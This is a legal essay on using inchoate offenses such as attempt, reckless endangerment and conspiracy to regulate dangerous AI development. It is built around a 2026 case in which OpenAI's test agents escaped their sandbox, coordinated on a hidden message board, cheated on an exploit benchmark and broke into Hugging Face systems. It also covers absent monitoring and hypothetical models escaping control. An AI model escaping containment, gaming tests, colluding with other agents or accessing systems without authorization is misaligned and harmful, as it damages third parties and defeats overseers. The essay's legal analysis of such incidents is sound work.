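# Criminal Offenses Without Harm as a Model for Regulating Dangerous AI Development

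## How criminal law reaches conduct before harm occurs

Most familiar crimes, such as murder and arson, involve a harm that has already happened. But a man who shoots at his neighbor and misses has also committed a crime, and so has a driver who gets home safely while far over the alcohol limit. Lawyers call such crimes inchoate offenses, though some keep the term for attempt, conspiracy and solicitation (asking another person to commit a crime). Cornford (2019), in *Inchoate Criminality*, uses it more broadly for any offense meant to prevent a later harm by criminalizing earlier conduct, including creating a risk or possessing a dangerous thing.

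Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do not intend to hurt anyone, but some of the harms they themselves warn about would be too large to repair. Legislators and legal scholars have therefore begun to ask whether some kinds of AI development should be crimes even before any harm occurs, much as building a bomb is.

Many observers already think that lawmakers have created too many crimes of this sort. Cornford describes their worries that these offenses lead to undeserved convictions, restrict citizens' liberty too much, and prevent harm less well than other measures the state could take. He concludes that lawmakers should be cautious about creating any new crime, but that there is no good argument for rejecting all inchoate offenses. If he is right, each offense has to be judged on its own details.

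### Conduct and fault

A crime generally has two parts, and the prosecution must prove both beyond a reasonable doubt. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is what the defendant did, along with any circumstances or results that the offense specifies. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the defendant's state of mind when doing it. According to a Just Security guide to criminal liability and generative AI, society typically reserves punishment for people who deliberately did something forbidden, with some exceptions, because punishment can be so severe. Legislators leave the final harm out of the conduct element of an inchoate offense, and in exchange they often require a more culpable state of mind.

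The most influential American statement of fault is section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962. The Code is not law, but many US states drew on it for their criminal codes. Section 2.02 defines four levels of fault. Suppose a roofer, four stories up, has a load of broken tiles to get rid of.

- Purpose: causing the harm is the person's conscious object. The roofer throws a tile at a rival on the sidewalk, hoping to hit him.
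- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the harm will follow, whether or not they want it. The roofer tips the whole load onto a packed sidewalk because that is the quickest way to finish.
- Recklessness: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The roofer knows that people use the sidewalk and tips the load without looking.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of such a risk but was not. The roofer never thinks about the sidewalk at all.

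Negligence in the Code means a gross departure from reasonable care, so carelessness that would lose a civil lawsuit may not be enough for a conviction. The reckless roofer, unlike the negligent one, is aware of the risk. Their conduct may be identical, so a prosecutor who wants to prove recklessness needs evidence of what the roofer was thinking. If a statute does not specify a level of fault, the Code by default requires the prosecution to prove at least recklessness. English law has no equivalent list. Its courts work with intention, recklessness and negligence, and a jury may infer intention from the fact that a defendant foresaw the harm as virtually certain.

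### Attempt, endangerment, preparation and possession

Attempt is the inchoate offense closest to a completed crime. The prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to commit a particular crime and went far enough toward committing it. Somebody who poisons a colleague's tea intending to kill them is guilty of attempted murder even if the colleague pours the tea away. Carelessly leaving poison near the tea is not attempted murder, however great the danger, because there is no intent to kill.

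Endangerment offenses allow punishment before harm occurs, without proof that the defendant wanted anyone hurt. The prosecution must usually prove that the defendant was aware of the risk, but what it must prove about the danger itself depends on how the legislature wrote the offense. A concrete-danger offense requires proof that the conduct put someone at risk, so firing a rifle across a campsite qualifies only if there were campers. An abstract-danger offense bans a type of conduct because it is usually risky. A drunk driver can therefore be convicted on proof of the driving and the alcohol, even if the road was empty.

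Preparation offenses cover conduct at an earlier stage than attempt does. Section 5 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2006 covers any conduct in preparation for acts of terrorism, provided that the defendant intends to commit such acts or to help another person commit them. Renting a van can be enough. Because the conduct itself may be ordinary, the case depends almost entirely on proving the intention.

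In a possession offense, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly had control of an item. For some weapons, that is enough to convict unless the defendant has a permit. For items with innocent uses, such as crowbars, legislators usually also require either the prosecution to show that the defendant meant to use the item in a crime or the defendant to show a lawful purpose (a "reverse burden").

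The same facts can support charges for several of these kinds of offense. For AI development, they differ mostly in what a prosecutor would have to prove. Attempt and terrorism-style preparation offenses require a criminal aim, which an ordinary AI company does not have, but endangerment and some possession offenses can apply to people with legitimate aims.

### Licensing, civil penalties and tort

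Governments control most dangerous businesses without prosecuting anyone. Under a licensing system, a regulator decides in advance who may operate and on what terms, and can suspend the license of a company that breaks those terms. The legislature may also make it a crime to operate without a license.

A civil penalty is money that a government agency wins from a company in a lawsuit. The agency normally has to show only that its case is more likely true than not, and winning does not lead to a criminal conviction or prison. In tort, the law of civil wrongs, the person who suffered the loss sues for compensation under the same standard of proof. If nobody has suffered a loss, there is usually nothing to compensate. A victim can also choose not to sue, whereas a prosecutor can bring charges without the victim's permission.

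Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can put a company on probation, with a court supervising its reforms. Civil courts can also order a company to stop what it is doing, which weakens part of this contrast, but they cannot convict anyone of a crime or send an executive to prison for it.

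### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person approving each step.) OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21 and published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26.

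The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents got out of the sandbox and looked for ways to cheat on the test.

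OpenAI deliberately left some safeguards off so that it could measure the models' greatest capability. It used versions that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks and ran them without the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. OpenAI also had software that read the written reasoning of many of its agents and flagged misconduct, but it had not applied that software to these evaluations. This omission is harder to justify than the missing filters, because a monitor that only reads what agents write would not obviously have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim warrants some caution, because the company improved its monitoring after the incident, knowing what had happened.

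A lawyer would mainly ask what people at OpenAI knew and when. The best evidence is the company's August post and its technical report, which is summarized in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not learn of the board's existence | OpenAI |
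| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop | Axios |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity knocked out an internal service | The security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service; testing then resumed | OpenAI |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, which investigators connected to Hugging Face the next day | Staff began stopping the test runs and notified Hugging Face | OpenAI |

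By July 19 the break-in was over a week old. Hugging Face had found it independently, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that the company had reported the attack, by an unidentified AI system, to law enforcement. Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), said that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI knew. OpenAI says that its own security team discovered the activity internally. Both accounts can be true, and if they are, there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew of the intrusion while it was happening. A case against individuals would then have to rest on the risk they had noticed beforehand.

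Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13 and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked, so their report cannot establish what OpenAI's staff should have done.

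The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, according to Axios, and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a Modal Labs customer and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The security firm Rescana (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's later timeline, reports that the affected customer content consisted of five datasets, all related to this kind of test. No account mentions physical injury, which matters because many general endangerment statutes cover only a danger of death or serious bodily harm.

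In its August post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", wrote that it "should never have occurred", and conceded that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The technical report, as Axios quotes it, says only that the signals "could have" done so. The post's stronger wording comes close to the language of negligence, but a company can judge in hindsight that it should have acted earlier without admitting that anyone saw the danger at the time.

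### Lawsuits, but no criminal charge

Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry. Alabama's attorney general, however, issued a subpoena in August. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless to have continued testing after the behavior came to light (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Delaware's Department of Justice also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

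California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. It relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. The remedies Bonta seeks are all civil. He wants a court order changing the company's practices and the surrender of profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), along with penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

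*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Smalley reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious the others were is unclear, and the state complains that OpenAI refused to give details. In late July, OpenAI had said that its review had so far found nothing else of comparable severity or scale.

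OpenAI responded that it had published detailed reports, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The last point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after July that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. But a company will find it hard to argue that it could not foresee a danger the whole industry recognizes.

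No criminal charge over the incident was publicly known by December 5, 2026. The most obvious charge would be computer hacking. Alston & Bird (2026) write that a human who knowingly did what the agents did would have broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that the question is more complex when the actor is an autonomous agent. The Act's main access offense requires someone to intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and an AI agent is not a person a court can convict. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of real cyber harm should be an offense.

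Slabe concludes that no existing crime squarely fits, but not everyone would agree. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in September under California's Unfair Competition Law, partly for allegedly violating the state's computer access statute, which is part of the penal code. The group alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects, and courts often treat it as equivalent to knowledge. If the group could prove its allegation, it would have much of what is needed to establish a crime. The public record so far supports less than that. On June 27, staff traced an alert to agents that were communicating through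 an improvised message board, and let the test continue. It remains unclear which offense, if any, they or anyone else at the company committed.

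## Attempt and its requirement of criminal intent

If OpenAI's security team had stopped the agents just before they reached Hugging Face, a prosecutor could hardly have charged the staff with attempted hacking. A person attempts a crime only if they mean to commit it, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at the company wanted a break-in.

This intent can be harder to prove than the fault element of the completed crime. In England, someone who kills while meaning only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder. But attempted murder requires an intent to kill, as the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, explains in *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009).

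### How far the defendant must go

The narrowest test is whether the defendant has done the last act that the crime requires. Under this test, a sniper commits attempted murder by pulling the trigger, but not if police arrest the sniper a moment earlier. Courts have mostly looked for a somewhat earlier point at which an attempt begins.

In New York, that point was "dangerous proximity" to success. Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around the city looking for a man they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. They tried the bank and several building sites without finding him, and two police officers who had been following them arrested all four. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals had no doubt that Rizzo intended a robbery. But an attempt required acts so near to the crime that, in all reasonable probability, it would have happened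 without interference. The court reversed Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery because the men had not found anyone to rob. It noted that two of them were guilty of carrying pistols illegally, a crime that did not depend on how close they had come to committing the robbery.

The Model Penal Code reaches further back. Under section 5.01, which Open Casebook's *MPC 5.01 Criminal Attempt* reproduces, it is enough to take a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. One treatise, in *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, describes this as a shift of attention from what the defendant still had to do to what the defendant had already done. The step must also be "strongly corroborative" of the criminal purpose, meaning that it must be good evidence of what the defendant was planning. If they meet that standard, a judge may not dismiss any of the following as insufficient:

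- lying in wait for the intended victim, or searching for or following them
- luring the victim to the intended scene of the crime
- scouting the scene
- unlawfully entering the building, vehicle or enclosure where the crime is to take place
- possessing materials that are specially designed for the crime or that have no lawful use for the defendant in the circumstances
- possessing, collecting or making materials for the crime at or near the scene, with no lawful purpose
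- getting an "innocent agent", such as a courier who does not know what is in the parcel, to carry out part of the crime.

The first item describes what Rizzo did.

In England, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offense. The judge decides whether the defendant's conduct could meet this test, and the jury decides whether it does. Some results have been surprisingly favorable to defendants. In *Regina v Campbell* (1991), police stopped a man carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note within a yard of a post office. He admitted he had planned to rob it, but the Court of Appeal held that he had still only been preparing. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school with a large knife, rope and masking tape and waited in a lavatory cubicle, allegedly to seize a boy. The court accepted that his intention was clear, but quashed his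 conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not made contact with any pupil.

The Law Commission thought *Geddes* was wrong. On the same reasoning, a man caught creeping up behind his victim, ready to strangle him, would not be guilty of attempted murder. In 2007 the Commission had proposed splitting the offense in two, with "attempt" for last acts and "criminal preparation" for the steps immediately before them. It dropped the idea after most of those it consulted disagreed. Parliament had already dealt with the facts of *Geddes* by creating an offense of trespass with intent to commit a sexual offense.

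Later judges have read *Geddes* less strictly. Michael Stone entered Northern Ireland's parliament building with homemade bombs and knives, planning to kill two politicians, and lit the fuse of one bomb to create a diversion. Security guards overpowered him at the entrance. In *The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone* (2011), the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland upheld his convictions for attempted murder. It denied that *Geddes* had created a last-act test, asked whether Stone had moved from planning the killings to carrying out the plan, and held that lighting the fuse was enough. The Law Commission has also suggested that courts may draw the line earlier when the intended crime is more serious. Someone working toward a mass killing would then cross it sooner than a would-be thief.

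### Impossibility and abandonment

A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has still attempted theft. Under both the Code and the 1981 Act, courts judge a defendant on the facts as he or she believed them to be. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords accordingly upheld the conviction of a man who thought a harmless substance was an illegal drug. The mistake must be about facts, however. Someone who does something lawful while wrongly believing it is a crime is not guilty of attempt, because no such crime exists.

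The Code, unlike English law, gives a defense to defendants who abandon the crime in time. The abandonment must be complete and voluntary. It does not count if they stopped because detection had become more likely, because the crime turned out to be harder than expected, or because they planned to try again at a better time.

### Why taking a risk is not an attempt

John Thacker was drunk when he and two friends passed a lamplit tent on a Virginia roadside. He said he would shoot the light out and fired three times. One bullet went through the head of the bed where a Mrs. Ratrie was lying with her baby, narrowly missing them both. A jury convicted Thacker of attempted murder, but the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed in *Thacker v. Commonwealth* (1922) because he had meant to hit the lamp. It was not enough that the shot would have been murder if it had killed her. The court quoted a treatise's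 example of someone who recklessly throws a piece of wood from a rooftop onto a busy sidewalk, which is murder at common law if the wood kills a passerby but not attempted murder if it only injures one. Virginia's courts still followed *Thacker* in 1974, holding in *Hargrave v. Commonwealth* that the use of a deadly weapon does not by itself prove an intent to kill.

Dwight Smallwood knew he had HIV, and a social worker had told him how to avoid passing it on. He then sexually assaulted three women at gunpoint without using a condom. A trial judge convicted him of attempted murder, but the Court of Appeals of Maryland reversed those convictions in *Dwight Ralph Smallwood v. State of Maryland* (1996).

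The Maryland judges accepted that exposing someone to a risk of death can be enough to prove an intent to kill, but only if death is a natural and probable result, as when a person fires a gun at somebody's head. The state had offered no evidence that a single exposure to HIV was nearly that likely to kill, and Smallwood had not said or done anything else to show that he wanted the women to die. The court contrasted him with a Louisiana man who had jabbed a victim with a used syringe while shouting that he would give the victim AIDS. The trial judge had sentenced Smallwood to 30 years for each attempted murder and five years for reckless endangerment, a conviction the court left in place.

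A person can sometimes be guilty of attempt without wanting the result, if they are almost certain it will follow. The Law Commission gives the example of a man who plants a bomb on an airplane to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are almost certain to die, and if the bomb fails to go off he should be guilty of attempted murder. The Code similarly covers people who have done everything needed to cause a result, believing that it will follow. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Part I. Criminal Attempt* (1972), which is based on the Code, covers steps in conduct "intended or known" to cause the result. Believing only that the result might follow is not enough under any of these rules.

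For attempts, English courts do accept recklessness about the circumstances of an offense, which lawyers there distinguish from the defendant's conduct and its consequences. In rape, for example, the victim's lack of consent is a circumstance. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Khan* (1990) that a man who intends intercourse and is reckless about whether the woman consents can be guilty of attempted rape, because recklessness about consent was then enough for rape itself. The Law Commission agreed with this approach, but its limits are unsettled. In *R v Pace*, a case about handling the proceeds of crime, the court required knowledge or belief that the property was stolen, as Ong explains in an article for a student law society. Even under *Khan*, recklessness about a consequence, such as somebody's death, is not enough for an attempt.

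### Three developers

A developer might retrain a publicly available biology model to help a group release a deadly pathogen in a subway. He intends the killings, and the retraining is strong evidence of his intent. Under section 5.01(3) of the Code, he is guilty of attempted murder even if the group never acts, because the subsection covers conduct designed to aid another person's crime. If he were planning to carry out the attack himself, the retrained model could count as material "specially designed" for it.

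Other tests would let him get further before committing an attempt. Under *Rizzo*, the retraining would come much too early, and an English court might well call it merely preparatory. The 1981 Act also rules out a charge of attempting to aid a crime. English prosecutors would turn instead to the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it an offense to encourage or assist a crime whether or not anyone commits it. All of these charges would be much harder to bring if he had published the same model for general use, aware only that somebody might misuse it.

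A second developer, at an ordinary AI company, is about to train a powerful model. She writes in a memo that it has perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of escaping the company's control and killing people, and she goes ahead. Her memo would be excellent evidence of recklessness, but on a charge of attempted murder it would help the defense, because it shows that she thought deaths were unlikely. The number of people at risk makes no difference. A one-in-twenty chance of a million deaths means 50,000 expected deaths, but she still neither wants anyone to die nor believes that anyone will. A prosecutor would need evidence that she thought deaths were practically certain, and few people who believed that about their own project would continue.

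Suppose a statute makes it a crime to train a model that can copy itself onto other computers and resist removal. The third developer sets out to train one, expecting to keep it safely contained. Her good motives are irrelevant, because the training she intends is itself the crime. Without the statute, she would not be attempting any crime, however dangerous the project. Starting the training run would very likely be a substantial step under the Code and more than merely preparatory in England. Buying computer chips would probably meet neither test, since chips have many lawful uses. It would be no defense that her method could never have worked. Under the Code, she would have a defense if she shut the run down after a genuine change of mind, but not if she did so because inspectors were on their way.

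The case is harder when a developer does not know whether her model will have the forbidden ability. Training produces the ability, so an English court could treat it as a consequence and require proof that she intended it. If the statute instead banned large training runs without a license, the lack of a license would be a circumstance, and under *Khan* recklessness about it might be enough. The wording of the ban could therefore determine whether a reckless developer is guilty of an attempt.

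U.S. federal law has no general attempt statute, so Congress would also have to prohibit attempts explicitly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its bans.

### Conspiracy and stacked offenses

Conspiracy applies earlier than attempt, once two or more people agree to commit a crime. English law requires no further act, while many American statutes require one of the conspirators to take a step, even a minor one. If the third developer and a colleague agree to train the forbidden model, they may be guilty before buying any chips. But they must intend to carry out the agreement, and what they agree to do must be a crime. The second developer and her team are not conspirators, because they have agreed only to run a risky project. In one respect, English law has a stricter mental requirement for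 conspiracy than for attempt. Under the conspiracy statute, which the Law Commission sets out, the parties must intend or know that any circumstance in the definition of the crime will exist, even if recklessness would be enough to convict someone who committed the crime itself.

The offense that applies to the third developer is already inchoate, since the legislature bans the model for what it might do later. An attempt charge adds a second inchoate offense to the first. If the legislature also made it a crime to prepare to train such a model, a prosecutor could charge someone with attempting to prepare. Someone who tried and failed to rent a data center might then be guilty, even though she would have had to make several more decisions before anyone could be hurt.

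English law allows some inchoate offenses to be stacked. A person who lends a car to the getaway driver for somebody else's robbery can be guilty of assisting an act of assistance. But the 1981 Act excludes attempts to conspire. When the Law Commission asked whether Parliament should remove that exclusion, only three of the eight respondents were in favor, including the Crown Prosecution Service and senior judges. The judges were thinking partly of terrorist recruitment, where the police may have evidence of only some of the conversations and be unable to show that anyone finally agreed. The other respondents generally thought the harm would be too remote, and the Criminal Bar Association warned that some people already regarded similar terrorism offenses as "thought crimes". The Commission made no recommendation, partly because the 2007 Act already covered most of the same conduct. American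 courts have sometimes refused to recognize attempted assault, on the ground that assault is already an attempted battery.

Stacking makes mistakes more likely because the earlier the law intervenes, the more ordinary the conduct is and the more the case depends on what the defendant supposedly meant to do next. Stacking can also extend a harsh rule to people who have done much less. The Law Commission's example is a 14-year-old boy who goes to a girl's bedroom for consensual sex, reasonably believing that she is 16, when she is 12. His mistake would be no defense to the completed offense, but the Commission argued that an attempt should require at least recklessness about her age. A licensing offense for AI training that required no fault would raise the same problem if prosecutors could also charge attempts to commit it.

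Some critics would rather have legislatures write narrow offenses for particular early steps. The Law Commission endorsed the criminal law scholar C. M. V. Clarkson's view that it is easier to judge whether the criminal law needs to be extended when lawmakers are considering specific acts and a clearly defined harm. A legislature worried about the third developer could, for instance, make it a crime to start a training run above a certain size without a license. Prosecutors could then charge her as soon as the run began, without proving what she hoped the model would be able to do.

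## Reckless endangerment and the problem of small chances of vast harm

Reckless endangerment is a better fit than attempted murder for the developer who wrote in a memo that her model had a one-in-twenty chance of escaping and killing people. She was not guilty of attempted murder, but for reckless endangerment a prosecutor has to show only that she knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk with other people's lives.

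The usual American version of reckless endangerment is section 211.2 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), an annotated edition of the 1962 text. Under it, a person commits a misdemeanor by recklessly engaging in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Earlier statutes covered particular dangers, such as reckless driving and the reckless use of guns. The drafters generalized them into one offense that a person can commit by any means, so it might extend to a technology unknown to them.

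To be reckless under section 2.02, a defendant must consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Doing so must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the defendant's situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the defendant knew.

### Where the offense exists

New York has two grades of reckless endangerment. The lesser grade, a misdemeanor under section 120.20 of the Penal Law, covers conduct that creates a "substantial risk of serious physical injury" (FindLaw, *Reckless endangerment in the second degree*). For the felony in section 120.25, the prosecution must prove both a "grave risk of death" and "depraved indifference to human life" (FindLaw, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*). Under the state's model jury instructions, a grave risk is never enough by itself, and the defendant must also not care how the risk turns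 out (New York Courts, *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree*, 2012).

That description does not really fit a developer who fears that her model might kill millions and spends a fifth of her budget trying to prevent it. So in New York, running an extremely dangerous AI project might be only a misdemeanor if the people responsible were worried enough about the danger.

Texas calls its version of the offense "deadly conduct". Under section 22.05(a), reproduced in Justia's *Deadly Conduct* (2024), the defendant must place another person in "imminent danger of serious bodily injury". FindLaw's *Deadly Conduct* lists this as a Class A misdemeanor. The maximum sentence for these misdemeanors is about a year in Texas, in New York and under the Code. The Code normally caps the fine for a misdemeanor at $1,000, but a court may instead impose a fine of twice what the offender gained from the crime,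 which could be a large sum for an AI company. None of these provisions raises the grade of the offense when the defendant endangers more people.

Neither federal law nor California law has a general offense of this kind. California has narrower ones, such as reckless driving, child endangerment and firing a gun with gross negligence. Congress has enacted endangerment crimes for certain industries, some of them tied to permits. The history of codification probably explains part of the gap. In a 1984 foreword to the Code, the Institute's director listed 34 states whose new criminal codes were influenced by it. By then, California's draft code had failed, and Congress had been working for more than a decade on a federal code that it never finished.

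This is a serious obstacle, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. A prosecutor in Pennsylvania could argue that danger to Pennsylvanians is a result that occurs in Pennsylvania, and that its courts therefore have jurisdiction. That argument would be novel for a danger that extends to the whole world. Prosecution would be no easier in England, where, according to the article *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the law punishes people only for endangering others in certain specific ways.

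### How likely a substantial risk must be

Nathan Hall, a former ski racer, worked on the lifts at Vail, Colorado. On the last day of the 1997 season, he skied down after his shift, flew off a knoll and hit another skier, Allen Cobb. The collision fractured the thickest part of Cobb's skull and killed him. Witnesses said Hall was out of control, skiing straight down a bumpy slope and leaning back with his arms out.

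Two lower courts refused to let a charge of reckless manslaughter go to trial. One of them reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is more likely than not, and skiing too fast rarely kills anyone. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain.

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court rejected that test and sent Hall to trial. It held that a risk can be substantial even if the chance of harm is well below 50%, because a court must consider both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The court gave the example of someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is at most one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. Hall's charge required a death and endangerment does not, but both offenses use the same definition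 of recklessness.

If a court looks only at probability, the revolver's one in six chance of killing someone is about 1,700 times worse than an AI system's one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. One in 10,000 is close to an average American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year, and few people would call that a substantial risk. If the court instead multiplies the probability by the number of deaths, the revolver causes one-sixth of an expected death and the AI system causes 800,000, which makes the AI system 4.8 million times worse.

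A court could also consider how likely it is that anybody will die. Suppose a factory releases a chemical that gives each of the world's eight billion people a separate one-in-10,000 chance of dying. The chemical is practically certain to kill people, about 800,000 of them, while the AI system will probably kill no one.

| Conduct | Risk to each person exposed | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
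|---|---|---|---|
| Firing the revolver once | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 0.17 |
| Running the AI system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Releasing the chemical | 1 in 10,000 | Practically certain | 800,000 |

*Hall* supports giving weight to the size of the harm, but the court did not have to decide whether endangering a thousand people is worse than endangering one. Section 211.2 refers only to danger to "another person". Still, most jurors would think a one-in-a-hundred chance of flooding a town was worse than the same chance of drowning a single swimmer.

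Multiplying probability by harm gives bad results at the extremes, however. One chance in 48 billion of killing everybody is one-sixth of an expected death, the same as for the revolver. Nobody can tell such a probability from one a thousand times smaller, so an expert willing to name a tiny number could make almost any research project look criminal. *Hall* is probably best read as saying that a larger harm lowers the probability the prosecution needs, but that the prosecution must have real evidence for whatever probability it alleges. A one-in-twenty chance of killing people could easily count as a substantial risk if the evidence supported it.

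### Whether the danger has to be real

Endangerment, unlike attempt, usually requires an actual danger. In 1976, Mary Trowbridge pointed her son's BB gun at two Pennsylvania police officers, who took cover and drew their guns. A jury convicted her of recklessly endangering them. In *Com. v. Trowbridge* (1978), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania reversed the conviction because the prosecution had no evidence that the gun was loaded. Pennsylvania's legislators had copied the first sentence of section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code but not the second, which presumes danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not they believe it is loaded.

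New York's highest court similarly refused to convict a man of endangerment for pulling the trigger of a jammed pistol aimed at a police car. In *People v. Chrysler* (1995), it distinguished that case from one in which the gun worked and could have gone off by accident. A North Dakota court took the opposite view in *State v. Meier*, where the defendant had pointed an unloaded rifle at two officers.

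Suppose the developer's model never escapes, and later tests show it could not have. Her lawyer would compare the model to Trowbridge's unloaded gun. The prosecutor might reply that a revolver whose hammer falls on an empty chamber could not have killed anyone on that shot either, yet the Colorado judges had no doubt about the risk. It is hard to find a principle under which not knowing whether the chamber is loaded creates a risk but not knowing whether the gun is jammed does not. The prosecutor would have a much stronger case with evidence about the model itself, such as a test in which it had already broken out of a sandbox.

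The Colorado Supreme Court has also considered who must be in danger. Unlike the courts discussed earlier, it allows charges of attempt for some reckless crimes. Prosecutors used this rule against Isidore Griego, a drunk driver with seven earlier citations, alleging that he had endangered "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". In *People v. Griego* (2018), the majority held that his convictions could not stand because he had not put any discernible person at risk. Without this requirement, it reasoned, prosecutors could charge almost every drunk driver and many speeding drivers with a felony.

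In *Hall*, the court had accepted that a risk to people generally is enough. The two decisions are compatible if a prosecutor must show that somebody was within reach of the danger but need not identify who would have died. A system capable of killing everyone would have everyone within reach, so its developer could not argue, as a drunk driver on an empty road could, that nobody was at risk. But judges who worried about making every drunk driver a felon would surely worry about doing the same to AI researchers.

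### Benefits, rivals and ordinary industry practice

Whether a risk is justifiable depends on the purpose of taking it. The Colorado judges used the example of an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient, who will certainly die without it. A surgeon who operates takes an enormous risk but is not reckless.

AI developers say their systems will cure diseases and make people richer. If a court counts expected deaths, it should also count expected lives saved. About 170,000 people die every day, so a project that sped up medical progress enough to prevent five days' worth of deaths would more than offset the 800,000 expected deaths in the example. If the chance of killing everyone were one in a hundred, the expected toll would be 80 million, and the project would have to prevent about 470 days' worth of deaths to offset it.

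The surgeon's patient, however, bears the risk, receives the benefit, and has normally agreed to the operation, whereas most of the people whom an AI project might kill have not agreed to the risk. The relevant comparison is also between proceeding now and proceeding later, not between having AI and never having it. If six more months of testing would remove half the danger, the developer has to justify refusing to wait, and the eventual cure for cancer does not do that by itself.

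Developers also argue that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the system anyway, and this argument can have merit. If a rival's system would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and a careful company could lower that to 8% by building it first, the company would reduce the danger. But it would have to show that the rival was likely to succeed, that its own entry would not just make everyone hurry, and that the reduction was real. A company that stands to make billions by going ahead is badly placed to judge these questions impartially.

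If courts accepted the argument too readily, every company in a race could use it, and none would be guilty of the danger they had created together. The argument is also weaker when the rivals are domestic than when they are foreign, because a prosecutor could charge domestic rivals too. The Code has a separate "choice of evils" defense for people who break the law to prevent something worse, but it is unavailable against a charge of recklessness if the defendant recklessly helped cause the emergency. That exception might exclude a company that had started the race.

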